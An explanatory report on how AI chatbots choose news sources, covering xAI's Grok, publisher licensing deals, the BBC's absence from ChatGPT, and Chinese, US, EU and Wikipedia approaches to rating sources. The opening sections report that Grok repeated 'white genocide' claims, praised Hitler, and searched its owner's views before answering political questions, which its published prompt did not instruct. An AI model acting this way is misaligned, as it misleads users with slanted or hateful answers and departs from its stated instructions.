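The clearest example of an owner's preferences entering an AI system is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. In February 2025 users noticed an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed it and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and had changed the prompt without asking anyone. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out.

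If that explanation is right, Musk did not order the change, but the episode still shows a problem with the argument that developers should decide because they can act quickly. Developers can revise a source policy in minutes because a single edit to the prompt changes it for every user, and at xAI one employee could make that edit without review. This happened again in May, when a staff member added a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa and Grok repeated such claims in public.

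In the summer, xAI changed how Grok treated the press as a whole. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and had objected to its use of Rolling Stone and the left-leaning watchdog Media Matters. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in early July xAI instructed the chatbot to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the prompt. According to a New York Times analysis summarised by The Decoder, a technology news site, xAI told Grok on 11 July not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", its answers moved further to the right, and the company restored an earlier prompt on 15 July.

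The July instruction on the media has some merit. An opinion column is subjective, and a careful reader would discount it. Yang also found that the news outlets that AI search systems cite lean liberal, so Musk's complaint had some basis. The February instruction has no such defence, because it hid criticism of two named men, one of whom owned the company.

xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, which is how users caught the February line. The published text has not always been complete, though. Willison found that a sentence xAI blamed for the antisemitic answers in July did not appear in the history of its published prompts. The prompt doesn't determine everything either. When Grok 4 came out that month, users saw it searching for Musk's opinions before it answered questions on abortion or immigration. The Decoder notes that the official prompt contained no such instruction and asked for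 sources "representing all parties and stakeholders". xAI said it had put a stop to the searches.

In October 2025 xAI also launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compares Grokipedia's references with Wikipedia's, using the list where English Wikipedia's editors grade frequently discussed sources.

| Grade on Wikipedia's list | Share of Wikipedia's citations | Share of Grokipedia's citations |
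|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |

At least one source blacklisted by Wikipedia's editors appears in 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles, about nine times the rate on Wikipedia. Wikipedia was bound to do well by its own editors' standard, and Musk, who has long accused them of left-wing bias, is unlikely to accept that standard as fair. Most citations on both sites also fall outside the three grades. The comparison still shows that a developer's encyclopedia uses noticeably different sources from a community's, but citation counts can't show whether its articles are less accurate as a result.

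### What a licensing deal buys

By April 2026, rights holders and AI companies had signed about 280 content licensing deals, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026). OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal and The Times, was reportedly worth more than $250 million. OpenAI also has deals with the Financial Times, Le Monde and the German publisher Axel Springer. Some agreements end a lawsuit, as did the one between OpenAI and the Brazilian newspaper Folha, according to Tobitt's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026).

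A contract with a publisher can affect citations without favouritism. It may give the developer's crawler access to a site that would otherwise block it, or provide full articles when other publishers keep theirs behind a paywall. A developer could also rank its partners higher, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI does. In its explanation of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is committed to optimising responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue.

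The largest count so far is suggestive at best. *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes an analysis of 129.3 million citations by two marketing technology companies, Press Ranger and OtterlyAI. News pages from publishers with OpenAI deals averaged 10.2 ChatGPT citations in June 2026, compared with 6.9 for pages from other publishers. Google's licensees did slightly worse than other publishers on AI Overviews, and Perplexity's licensees did about the same as others there.

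OpenAI has mostly signed well-known English-language publishers, which ChatGPT might have cited often anyway. The same publishers had 46% more citations per page across all seven AI platforms in the study, nearly the same advantage as on ChatGPT alone. ChatGPT accounts for over half of those citations, so the similarity doesn't rule out an effect of the contracts, but it fits the simpler explanation that AI systems tend to cite big newspapers. The two companies that ran the study sell services related to AI visibility and did not publish how they chose the unlicensed publishers for comparison.

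Small publishers have reason to worry even if no developer ever favours a partner. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) points out that large publishing houses have the scale to negotiate and small ones do not. The chance to sign a deal may also be passing, since Pachal (2026) reports in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* that the big agreements appear to be slowing down.

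### The missing BBC

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, studied how these arrangements affect readers in one country. In October and November 2025, it put 100 news queries generated by Anthropic's Claude to four AI tools and analysed more than 2,500 links. It counted only citations in the text of an answer, and counted a repeated link once. Google produced an AI Overview for 61 of the queries. The table combines figures from IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) and Tobitt's *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (2026).

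| Tool | Answers citing the BBC | Most-cited news outlet | That outlet's share of news links | The BBC's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0% | The Guardian | 27% | Refuses use of its content; OpenAI complies |
| Gemini | 0% | The Guardian | 37% | Could opt out without affecting search |
| Google AI Overviews | 52.5% | BBC | 41% | Could not then opt out without affecting search |
| Perplexity | 36% | BBC | 31% | Blocks the crawler, but appears anyway |

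The BBC, Britain's most popular and most trusted news source, was missing from ChatGPT, the country's most widely used AI tool. ChatGPT cited the Guardian in 58% of its answers, The Telegraph in 4%, GB News in 3%, the Sun in 1% and the Daily Mail in none. IPPR's *AI's got news for you* attributes such patterns to "invisible editorial choices" by AI companies.

In the BBC's case, the choice was largely the BBC's own. An OpenAI spokesperson told City AM that the company respects publishers that do not want their content in ChatGPT's responses, and that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of public sources. The reply has some merit, because a developer that ignored the BBC's wishes would be overriding the people who produce the sources in order to give readers better-known ones. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare has accused Perplexity of ignoring such wishes by using undeclared crawlers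 to get around blocks. Perplexity said it respects robots.txt and had changed its contracts with outside crawling companies so that they would too.

Licensing explains less of the pattern than it seems to. The Guardian has a deal with OpenAI, but it was also the outlet Gemini cited most, which OpenAI's contract can't explain. The Sun is covered by News Corp's deal with OpenAI, yet it hardly appeared in ChatGPT's answers. IPPR asks how such financial relationships shape answers, but outsiders can't tell without more information from the companies. The experiment was also small, and IPPR notes that the sources an AI tool cites "can change overnight".

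The BBC's absence persisted into the following February, when Suzgun and colleagues ran their test. Although they had written every question from a BBC article, Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC, and GPT-5 did so 0.2% of the time. Grok 4 cited it 28.5% of the time, which the researchers suggest may be because xAI took a more permissive approach to crawling. Claude still answered 90.4% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 85.0%, which means they usually found the same facts on other sites and cited those sites instead, though the BBC had paid for the reporting.

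### Hindi questions, English sources

The same test covered six BBC services: US and Canada, Arabic, Afrique (in French), Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues used an AI model to write 25 multiple-choice questions per service from that day's articles, in that service's language, and put them to the six chatbots with web search switched on. This produced 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers.

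Average accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% for five of the services and 79.3% for Hindi, where every chatbot scored lowest. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, but often failed to find the relevant Hindi article and answered from an English page instead. English Wikipedia was the most-cited site for Hindi questions. In one case, the BBC Hindi article gave Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, but the chatbots answered with the 10–12% given on English-language maritime sites.

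That example also shows a weakness in the test. The researchers marked answers against the BBC article, so a chatbot could lose a point for repeating a figure that another competent source had published. English Wikipedia's lead was also narrow, with 3.1% of citations compared with 2.5% for the English-language Hindustan Times and 2.2% for the mainly Hindi outlet Aaj Tak. Chatbots relied on English sources for Russian questions too, without a comparable loss of accuracy. Reliance on English pages probably contributed to the lower accuracy in Hindi, along with poor indexing of Hindi sites and BBC Hindi's larger share of local stories, which the chatbots handled poorly in every language.

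The scores are a favourable estimate. When the researchers removed the answer options from one day's questions in April, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points. OpenAI also changed the product during the test, withdrawing GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February, the fifth day.

In its standard reply to tests of this kind, Google told NPR that the propaganda queries were "rare" and did not represent normal use, and that many of the supposed failures had given readers useful context and links. That is a reasonable objection to a test of 30 questions about obscure hoaxes, but it would be a poor answer to someone asking about the day's news in Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers. But searching across languages can also help readers. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about conspiracy theories debunked only on a Turkish-language page,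 which a chatbot found and summarised in English.

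## The view that governments should decide or set the rules

Neither NewsGuard nor OpenAI answers to voters. Supporters of a government role argue that a public authority with the power to enforce rules should have a say in the choice of sources if that choice affects what hundreds of millions of people read. These supporters disagree about what the authority should do. China's government lists the outlets whose news others may republish. The US government refuses to buy AI models with a partisan slant. The European Union requires large platforms to give a recognised news outlet a chance to respond before they restrict its posts. An objection to one of these powers often doesn't apply to the others.

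### Naming the approved sources

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued its first list of approved news sources in 2015. The list included 381 media organisations, and its stated purpose was to stamp out false information, according to Radio Free Asia's *China Media Website Whitelist Targets 'False Information'*. China Media Project (2025), a research group that follows the Chinese press, reports that the August 2025 version has 1,456 entries, made up of 286 national outlets, 1,074 provincial outlets and 96 government platforms, such as the Shenzhen city government's WeChat account. Websites and apps that republish news may take it only from these sources, which rules out the foreign press and ordinary social media accounts.

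The legal basis is Article 15 of the *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017), available in English from DigiChina. The regulations define news broadly, as reporting and comment on sudden incidents and on public affairs, including politics, the economy, military matters and foreign affairs. A site that republishes a story must name its source, author and editor, avoid distorting it, and make sure that others can trace it. In serious cases the regulator can stop a site from updating its news and fine it up to 30,000 yuan, about $4,000.

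Traceability is the best argument for the system. When a false story spreads, the authorities can find out where it started and who passed it on. They can then hold someone responsible, whereas NewsGuard can only lower a source's score.

But the CAC has also dropped some of China's most respected outlets. Caixin, a privately funded financial magazine, was on the early lists but not the 2021 one. In a statement to the news agency AP and others, the CAC said it had removed outlets to maintain the list's "seriousness and credibility", but did not accuse Caixin of getting anything wrong. The CAC also said the same update added sources with the correct political orientation. In 2025 it dropped the magazine Sanlian Life Weekly too. Lingua Sinica's *Whitelist Wipeout* (2025) notes that the magazine had recently published investigations into flooding in Beijing and arrests across regional boundaries,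 and that both stories later vanished from Chinese platforms. The timing suggests that the CAC was punishing the magazine, though it isn't proof.

The 2017 regulations deal with republishing and do not mention AI. A chatbot that summarises a Caixin article in its own words is not obviously republishing it. The more important rules for AI concern training data and appear in the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft it. Before collecting data from a source (a web domain, data supplier or open dataset), a developer must check a random sample of it for "illegal and unhealthy information", and further checks follow.

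| Stage | What the developer or an assessor checks | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Before collection | Random sample of each proposed source | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy |
| After collection | Random sample of the data from each source | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy |
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | At least 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
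| The model's output | Sample of what the model generates | At least 90% acceptable |

A dataset drawn entirely from sources at the 5% limit would be about 95% acceptable and would fail the manual check, so developers have to filter individual items as well as whole sources.

"Illegal and unhealthy" covers 29 kinds of content. Many countries restrict some of them, such as defamation and breaches of privacy. The list includes spreading "false and harmful information", but also harming the national image and undermining social stability, which an accurate story can do. The test therefore works like a blocklist and doesn't measure reliability. Suppose a developer samples 1,000 articles from a news site and decides that 60 of them harm the national image. That is 6%, so the developer must leave out the whole site, even if every article is true. A gossip site with 40 false and harmful stories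 per 1,000 would pass.

The government writes the categories and the companies apply them, so a cautious company has a reason to exclude any source that might cause trouble. The standard also requires developers to combine foreign sources "reasonably" with domestic ones, but it sets no ratio. It forbids them to collect pages that a publisher has closed to crawlers through robots.txt, a rule that many Western publishers would welcome.

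The 5% limit does not apply to pages that a chatbot fetches while answering a question, because they are not training data. The answer must still pass the output test, which covers the same 29 kinds of content, plus two more for services such as medical information. A developer also cannot comply by having its model refuse to answer, because the recommended assessment includes at least 500 questions that a model should not refuse, on subjects including China's political system, history and heroic martyrs.

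The standard is formally a recommendation, and its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology think it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce its stricter parts. But it supports a filing system that is compulsory for AI services able to influence public opinion. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) counts 48 new services that completed their filings in January and February 2026. Companies also seem to be responding to pressure. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), a September report by the state news agency Xinhua, quotes the regulator's claim that Doubao, Qwen, Ernie Bot and Tencent's Yuanbao had tightened their review of training and output content during a national campaign.

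### Forbidding partisan slant

The US government has no comparable list. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025). It argues that Americans will rely on AI to learn and to follow events, that ideology built into a model makes its answers less accurate, and that the government has a duty not to buy such models. Its first example is an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in its images. The order blames training that put diversity ahead of accuracy, and calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) one of the most destructive of these ideologies. It applies only to models that federal agencies buy, and says the federal government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market.

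Agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool, and developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into its outputs unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

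The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal spending, told agencies how to apply this in December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI", so the neutrality requirement no longer singles out one side's ideas. Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

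- a policy on acceptable use;
- a model, system or data card, in which the developer summarises how it built and tested the product;
- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

An agency can ask for more if it thinks the use requires it, including system prompts, the results of bias tests, details of training done abroad and any changes a developer made to satisfy a foreign government. It can also ask about features that make a model cite its sources. OMB does not specifically ask for a list of preferred or excluded outlets, although a system prompt like Evrópuvefur's would reveal one.

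Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The Department of Energy sent its contracting officers instructions on 8 May, two months after the deadline. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), from the department, contains a clause for them to put into contracts. A contractor has to test for political bias, check every year that the system still complies, give notice of important changes to its training sources where it can disclose them, and correct any bias at its own expense. If it doesn't, the department can withhold payment or end the contract. The clause does not yet apply to the department's management and operating contracts, under which contractors run most of its national laboratories.

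### Whether a source list is an "ideological judgment"

Neither the order nor M-26-04 mentions source lists. If a company sold an agency a research assistant that ignores every outlet with a NewsGuard score below 60, the exclusion would meet the part of the wording about intent, because the company chose it. A preference for certain outlets that the model picked up in training, without anyone planning it, probably would not. This is odd, because the agency can read and challenge a written list much more easily than a learned preference.

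The company would reply that its list is neither partisan nor ideological, because NewsGuard's criteria concern things like corrections and ownership. It could add that the truth-seeking principle refers to "reliable information", and that a developer can't recognise it without some judgment about sources. Critics of NewsGuard would answer that a list can have a partisan effect whatever its criteria. The order's ban on encoded judgments depends on the developer's intent, which favours the company. The list also affects what the model writes only indirectly, through what it reads, though an agency might see little difference.

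Publishing the list would further strengthen the company's position, because the order allows judgments that are readily accessible to the user, and vendors can meet this requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. A confidential list, like the Global Disinformation Index's, would not qualify for this exception. Read literally, the exception might have covered even the highly partisan line in Grok's prompt that shielded Musk and Trump, because users could read it. An agency could still have objected that the line made the model less truthful.

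The Energy Department's clause is stricter. A system's default answers must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", whether or not the developer intended it. The clause keeps the exception for users who ask for a particular perspective, but not the one for judgments that users can readily see. It also makes contractors promise to use "curated data sources" to keep answers factual, which requires someone to choose the sources. A contractor could therefore comply with the order but break the clause if its chosen sources turned out to lean one way. That would depend largely on how the department measured the lean. The safest choice is probably a public list of sources with nonpolitical selection criteria, plus tests of the system's answers.

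### Protecting recognised media

The European Media Freedom Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates how very large online platforms remove or restrict content from recognised media outlets, but it does not specify which outlets to promote. Article 18 applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and X. Before such a platform removes a recognised outlet's content for breaking the platform's terms, it must tell the outlet, explain why and allow 24 hours for a reply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA)* (2026). Bellissens (2026) notes in *Publication of guidelines relating to Article 18 of EMFA* that the duty also covers restricting content.

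The main argument for this is that news loses its value quickly, so a newspaper gains little from winning an appeal a week after an election. The Media Board (2026), which brings together the EU's national media regulators, welcomed the Commission's guidance as a step towards protecting editorial content that meets professional standards.

To qualify, an outlet must declare to the platform that it discloses its owners, is editorially independent of governments and political parties, and either answers to a media regulator or follows a widely recognised code of editorial standards. It must also declare that it doesn't publish AI-generated material without human review. The platform decides whether to accept the declaration, but if it reasonably doubts the claim about regulation or standards, it must ask the regulator or the body that runs the code. Article 18's criteria, like those of the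 Journalism Trust Initiative, cover how an outlet works and not whether its stories are true. Qualifying entitles an outlet to a hearing but doesn't raise its ranking.

This leaves much of the power with the platforms. In *Institutionalising platform dependence*, van Drunen (2026) argues that by relying on the companies to carry out the procedure, the law risks strengthening the control over journalism that it was supposed to limit. The paper calls for structural measures instead. There is little evidence yet on how the procedure works. Platforms published their first reports under Article 18 in 2026, and in September Pitz (2026), in *Ein Privileg, das kaum ankommt* (roughly, "a privilege that hardly gets through"), found that the figures gave an incomplete picture of how often platforms still intervene against journalistic content.

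Article 18 almost certainly doesn't cover a chatbot that leaves a newspaper out of its answers. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026) describe safeguards against the moderation of media content by very large online platforms. Article 18 doesn't cover Google's AI Overviews because EU law puts very large search engines in a separate category. Grok is the closest case because it runs inside X. A newspaper could claim a hearing if X hid its post for breaking X's rules, but if Grok read the paper's website and cited a competitor, X would not have moderated anything the paper had posted.

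The EU could also address AI answers through its election guidelines. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines* covers generative AI on large platforms and large search engines. However, it concerns risks to elections, and a duty to reduce those risks would not give newspapers a right to appear in answers.

Britain has done more to regulate the terms between Google and publishers than the treatment of news in AI answers. The opt-out that the competition regulator imposed in June 2026 lets a newspaper leave AI Overviews but does not entitle it to fair placement there. In January the regulator also proposed requiring Google to show that it ranks results fairly, including in its AI features. Such a rule would give a publisher grounds to complain about an unexplained drop in ranking without requiring the state to decide which newspapers deserve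 trust. British prominence law guarantees public service broadcasters a prominent position, but it was written for television. The Media Act 2024 extends it to their apps on smart TVs, and in 2025 the media regulator Ofcom recommended new legislation to make their programmes easier to find on YouTube. A similar rule for chatbots would have to specify how often answers should cite the BBC and what should happen if the BBC doesn't want to be cited.

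### The government as judge of its own coverage

The main objection to a government role is that governments would be judging the newspapers that report on them. A minister who can lower a newspaper's standing can do so to punish it for an embarrassing story, and the public may never learn the real reason. Caixin and Sanlian Life Weekly are examples from a one-party state, but elected politicians face the same temptation. If the Icelandic government had drawn up the source list for questions about fishing grounds, it would have been choosing who could report on its own European policy.

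Defenders of a government role reply that private companies also have interests, and that voters can't vote a company out. People who disliked xAI's changes to Grok could only complain or stop using it. This is a strong argument for government rules, but a weaker one for a government list of trusted sources. Voters depend on the press to judge a government's record, so a government that ranks the press can weaken voters' ability to hold it to account.

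The usual defence of the American rules is that they apply only to what the state buys. An agency that pays for a research tool can reasonably require that it not campaign for a party, just as it can require that it work. Companies that dislike the terms can sell to someone else. The Supreme Court has accepted such conditions up to a point. In Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society (2013), it held that the government may decide what a programme it funds should say, but may not use the money to control what the recipient says outside the programme. Under that reasoning, a rule about the version of a model an agency uses is much safer legally than a rule about the version everyone else uses.

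The model a company sells to the government is often the same one it sells to everyone else. The order tells agencies to buy only models "developed in accordance with" the two principles, but companies develop models before anyone knows who the customers will be. A company could cheaply give the government its own system prompt or source list. Changing what a model learned in training is expensive, and a company that had to do so for federal buyers would probably sell the result to everyone. OMB seems to know that rules can spread this way, since it lets agencies ask whether a vendor has altered its model to satisfy another government.

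The US government has other ways to influence companies that rate sources or use the ratings, as the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of NewsGuard showed. In July 2026 the commission issued a draft policy statement on the manipulation of AI systems' output, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly newsletter from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. The commission enforces consumer protection law against private businesses, so a final version could affect products that the government never buys.

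The risk to the press depends on how closely officials examine individual outlets. China's regulator decides on each one by name. An American contracting officer looks at a model's answers, but must judge the outlets behind them if a vendor's source list is disputed. Article 18's criteria are ownership, independence and oversight, which leave less room for political favour, provided the regulator a platform consults is independent of the government.

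## The view that an open community or the general public should decide

Supporters of open rating want to spread the choice of sources among so many people that no owner, customer or minister can control it. People have different biases, so if enough of them judge the same newspaper, many of their errors should cancel out, whereas fifty analysts with the same training may all make the same mistake. Supporters also consider an open process more legitimate, because when volunteers argue in public, an outsider can read their reasons, join in and try to get the decision reversed. Nobody can do that with Google's ranking formula.

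Wikipedia's editors discuss a source until they reach a joint decision, while a survey asks people separately and combines their answers. The editors probably know more about the sources, but a survey can recruit a representative sample of the public.

### How Wikipedia's editors grade a source

Since 2018, English Wikipedia's editors have kept a list of frequently disputed outlets, called the perennial sources list because the same arguments kept coming back. A discussion usually begins when an editor asks on a public page, the reliable sources noticeboard, whether an outlet is good enough to cite. Other editors can reply without giving their real names or showing any qualifications. For a contentious question, someone can open a request for comment, a more formal discussion that usually runs for about a month. An experienced editor who took no part then closes it and writes down what the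 participants agreed. The closer is supposed to weigh arguments rather than count votes, so three people who document a pattern of false stories should matter more than ten who give no reasons.

According to *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/Instructions*, an outlet normally gets an entry on Wikipedia's list of perennial sources after two significant discussions or one completed request for comment. A noticeboard discussion with the outlet's name in the heading needs only two editors to count as significant, so the same two editors could get a newspaper listed by discussing it twice. Whoever writes the entry must give more weight to newer, more detailed and better-attended discussions, and a request for comment on the noticeboard overrides all other discussions. The entry then gets one of four grades, and an outlet may also be on a separate blacklist.

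| Status | What it means | What happens when an editor cites the source |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Good reputation for checking facts and correcting errors in its own field | Others normally accept it |
| No consensus | Editors disagree, or trust it only in some circumstances | They judge each use separately |
| Generally unreliable | Poor record, or little editorial control | They normally remove it, and always for claims about living people |
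| Deprecated | A request for comment ended in a general ban | Software may show a warning, which the editor can dismiss |
| Blacklisted | Persistent abuse, usually spam | Software blocks the link unless someone grants an exception |

According to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, blacklisting is mainly a measure against spam. A developer who turned the table into a five-point scale of accuracy would therefore mistake its last row, for blacklisted sources, for the lowest accuracy rating.

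An editor needs new evidence or a new argument to change a source's status. Only a newer request for comment can overturn an older one, and editors may treat repeated attempts to reopen a recent decision as disruption, according to Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*. After four calendar years without discussion, editors mark an entry as stale but normally keep applying it.

The list avoids some of the problems of a single grade because editors can grade different periods of an outlet's work separately. They have given CNET, a technology site, three grades: generally reliable until October 2020, no consensus for the next two years under a new owner, and generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI. Editors can also grade an outlet's politics coverage separately from the rest, while NewsGuard's score for The New York Times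 covers both together.

Coverage is a bigger problem. The list includes only sources that people have argued about, so an excellent journal may be missing because nobody has doubted it. An AI system that gave every unlisted source a low default weight would penalise such a journal. Each language edition also makes its own decisions, so a developer who wanted to follow "the community" would have to choose which edition's decisions to use. Persian Wikipedia relies heavily on Iranian state media, and in 2022 EU researchers found Russian disinformation sites cited in several other editions although English Wikipedia had blacklisted them.

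Some Wikipedia editors think the perennial sources list is now used for more than it was meant for. One complained on its talk page that it had become a list of "approved and unapproved sources", and that some entries were based on discussions among fewer than five people.

### The ruling on the Anti-Defamation League

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, had a "generally reliable" grade until 2024, with a note that some editors considered it biased on Israel and the Palestinians. In April 2024 editors began discussing separately whether the ADL was reliable on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, on antisemitism, and in its hate symbol database. About 120 editors took part over two months.

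Some defended the ADL in every context. Its critics pointed out that it had started counting some pro-Palestinian protests as antisemitic incidents. They also argued that the definition of antisemitism it used was broad enough to cover ordinary criticism of Israel. In June, an administrator who assessed the discussion found substantial evidence that the ADL acted as a "pro-Israeli advocacy group" and had published misinformation on the conflict without retracting it.

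Wikipedia editors rated the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) "generally unreliable" on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, including where the conflict overlaps with antisemitism. They still regard it as roughly reliable on antisemitism unrelated to Israel or Zionism. They accept its hate symbol database as evidence that a symbol exists, but not for the symbol's history.

The ADL called the decision part of a "campaign to delegitimize" it, and more than 40 Jewish organisations objected. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, replied that it "has not, and does not, intervene" when the community classifies a source. That policy protects editors from pressure from donors and governments, but it also leaves the ADL, like a publisher that objects to its NewsGuard score, with no outside body to appeal to.

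The ruling was much narrower than the ban reported in headlines, and anyone can read the arguments behind it. It's less clear whether the 120 participants were a fair sample of informed opinion. They chose to take part, and the subject attracts people with strong views, so they may well have shared a bias.

### The charge that the list excludes conservatives

Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and has criticised it for years, wants to abolish its list of source ratings. The idea is one of nine proposed reforms he published in September 2025, according to his article in The Blaze, *How do you solve a problem like Wikipedia?* In *Abolish source blacklists*, he notes that editors rate The New York Times, CNN and the left-wing magazines The Nation and Mother Jones as generally reliable. They have deprecated Breitbart, The Daily Caller and The Epoch Times, and consider the New York Post, The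 Federalist and much of Fox News's reporting generally unreliable.

Editors describe the list as an information page, but Sanger says they treat it as binding. He has a point, since a typical citation lasts less than a third as long once editors have deprecated or blacklisted its source. He argues that Wikipedia therefore covers stories first reported by conservative outlets late or not at all. His examples include Hunter Biden's laptop and the theory that Covid-19 came from a laboratory. He adds that conservatives have given up editing political articles because they can't use the sources they trust. If so, this undermines the main argument for an open community, because errors can cancel out only if people who err in the other direction also take part.

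Sanger would let editors cite far more outlets if they name the source of each controversial claim. An encyclopedia article has room for many sources, but an AI system that reads five pages before it answers would still have to leave out nearly all of them.

Republican politicians have taken up the complaint. Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, quotes a report that Sanger's proposals set off "a fresh chorus of Republican calls for reform". In October 2025 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation alleging left-wing bias and objecting to the source list, among other things. He had earlier challenged Microsoft over NewsGuard.

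Wikipedia's editors answer that they grade sources on accuracy, not politics, and point to left-wing sites they have also marked down. They rate Daily Kos generally unreliable, and in 2018 they deprecated Occupy Democrats "à la the Daily Mail", according to Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/6*. The Mail had become the first deprecated source the year before. Fox News also kept its good grade for a decade after editors agreed it was biased. They withdrew that grade for its politics and science coverage only in 2020, citing its coverage of Covid-19 and its false reports of "no-go zones" in British cities. This history suggests that Fox's conservative outlook alone did not decide its grade, but a few examples can't rule out a bias across the whole list. Ruling one out would take evidence from outside Wikipedia on whether right-leaning outlets make more errors.

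Sanger also tried to change Wikipedia from within by proposing a group of editors called WikiProject Intellectual Diversity. While others debated whether to recognise it, he linked to the debate on X, where he had 91,000 followers. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’* reports that editors then banned him indefinitely for recruiting outsiders to sway a decision. Sanger called the proceedings a "kangaroo court", and editors had in fact first imposed the ban before the required 72 hours of discussion ended. They lifted it and reimposed it once the time had passed.

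Wikipedia needs some rule against recruiting people to a discussion, since without one any celebrity or government could win by sending followers. But the rule also favours existing participants, because a critic who thinks the community is unrepresentative is not allowed to invite the missing people to the debate.

### Asking a sample of the public

The organizers of a survey can avoid this problem by choosing who takes part. In *Fighting misinformation*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) asked two groups of Americans (1,010 and 970 people) how familiar they were with 60 news sources and how much they trusted each one. The sources were mainstream outlets, "hyperpartisan" sites that give misleading accounts of real events, and "fake news" sites that mostly invent stories. The researchers combined the answers so that Democrats and Republicans had equal weight.

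MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?* gives average trust scores from one of the surveys, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Sources | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream outlets | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Fox News | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Hyperpartisan sites | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Fake news sites | 1.9 | 1.7 |

The parties disagreed about the mainstream press but agreed about the worst sites. In the combined ratings, every mainstream outlet scored higher than every hyperpartisan and fake news site, except for the left-leaning magazine Salon in one survey. The public's ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with those of eight professional fact-checkers, where 1 is a perfect match.

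Nieman Lab's *Individually, people aren't great at judging news sources* (2019) points out that the agreement behind that figure came largely from the low marks both groups gave to bad sites. They disagreed much more about mainstream outlets. The public could therefore help draw up a blocklist, but its ratings are a weaker basis for ranking The Guardian against The Telegraph, the kind of choice an AI system makes far more often.

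The method works partly because people don't know the sites. In 2018, Facebook planned to count only ratings from users who were familiar with an outlet. When Pennycook and Rand tested this rule, the crowd became much worse at telling good sources from bad, because people who know a fake news site tend to be its readers. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Republicans who knew the hyperpartisan sites trusted them slightly more than mainstream ones (0.45 compared with 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1).

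People may rate sites differently when they think something depends on the result. *Will the crowd game the algorithm?* (Epstein, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) tested this with 984 Americans, who each rated 30 sites drawn from a pool of 89. The researchers told half of them that the overall results would go to Facebook, to help it show more people content from trusted sites. The other half thought they were answering an ordinary survey.

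Those who expected to influence Facebook gave slightly more partisan answers, but Democrats and Republicans shifted by similar amounts in opposite directions, so the averages hardly changed. The correlation with fact-checkers was 0.877 in this group and 0.868 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is encouraging, although people might try harder to influence the result if Facebook itself were asking. The researchers suggest that platforms invite raters instead of letting anyone vote, which makes it difficult for an organised group to join.

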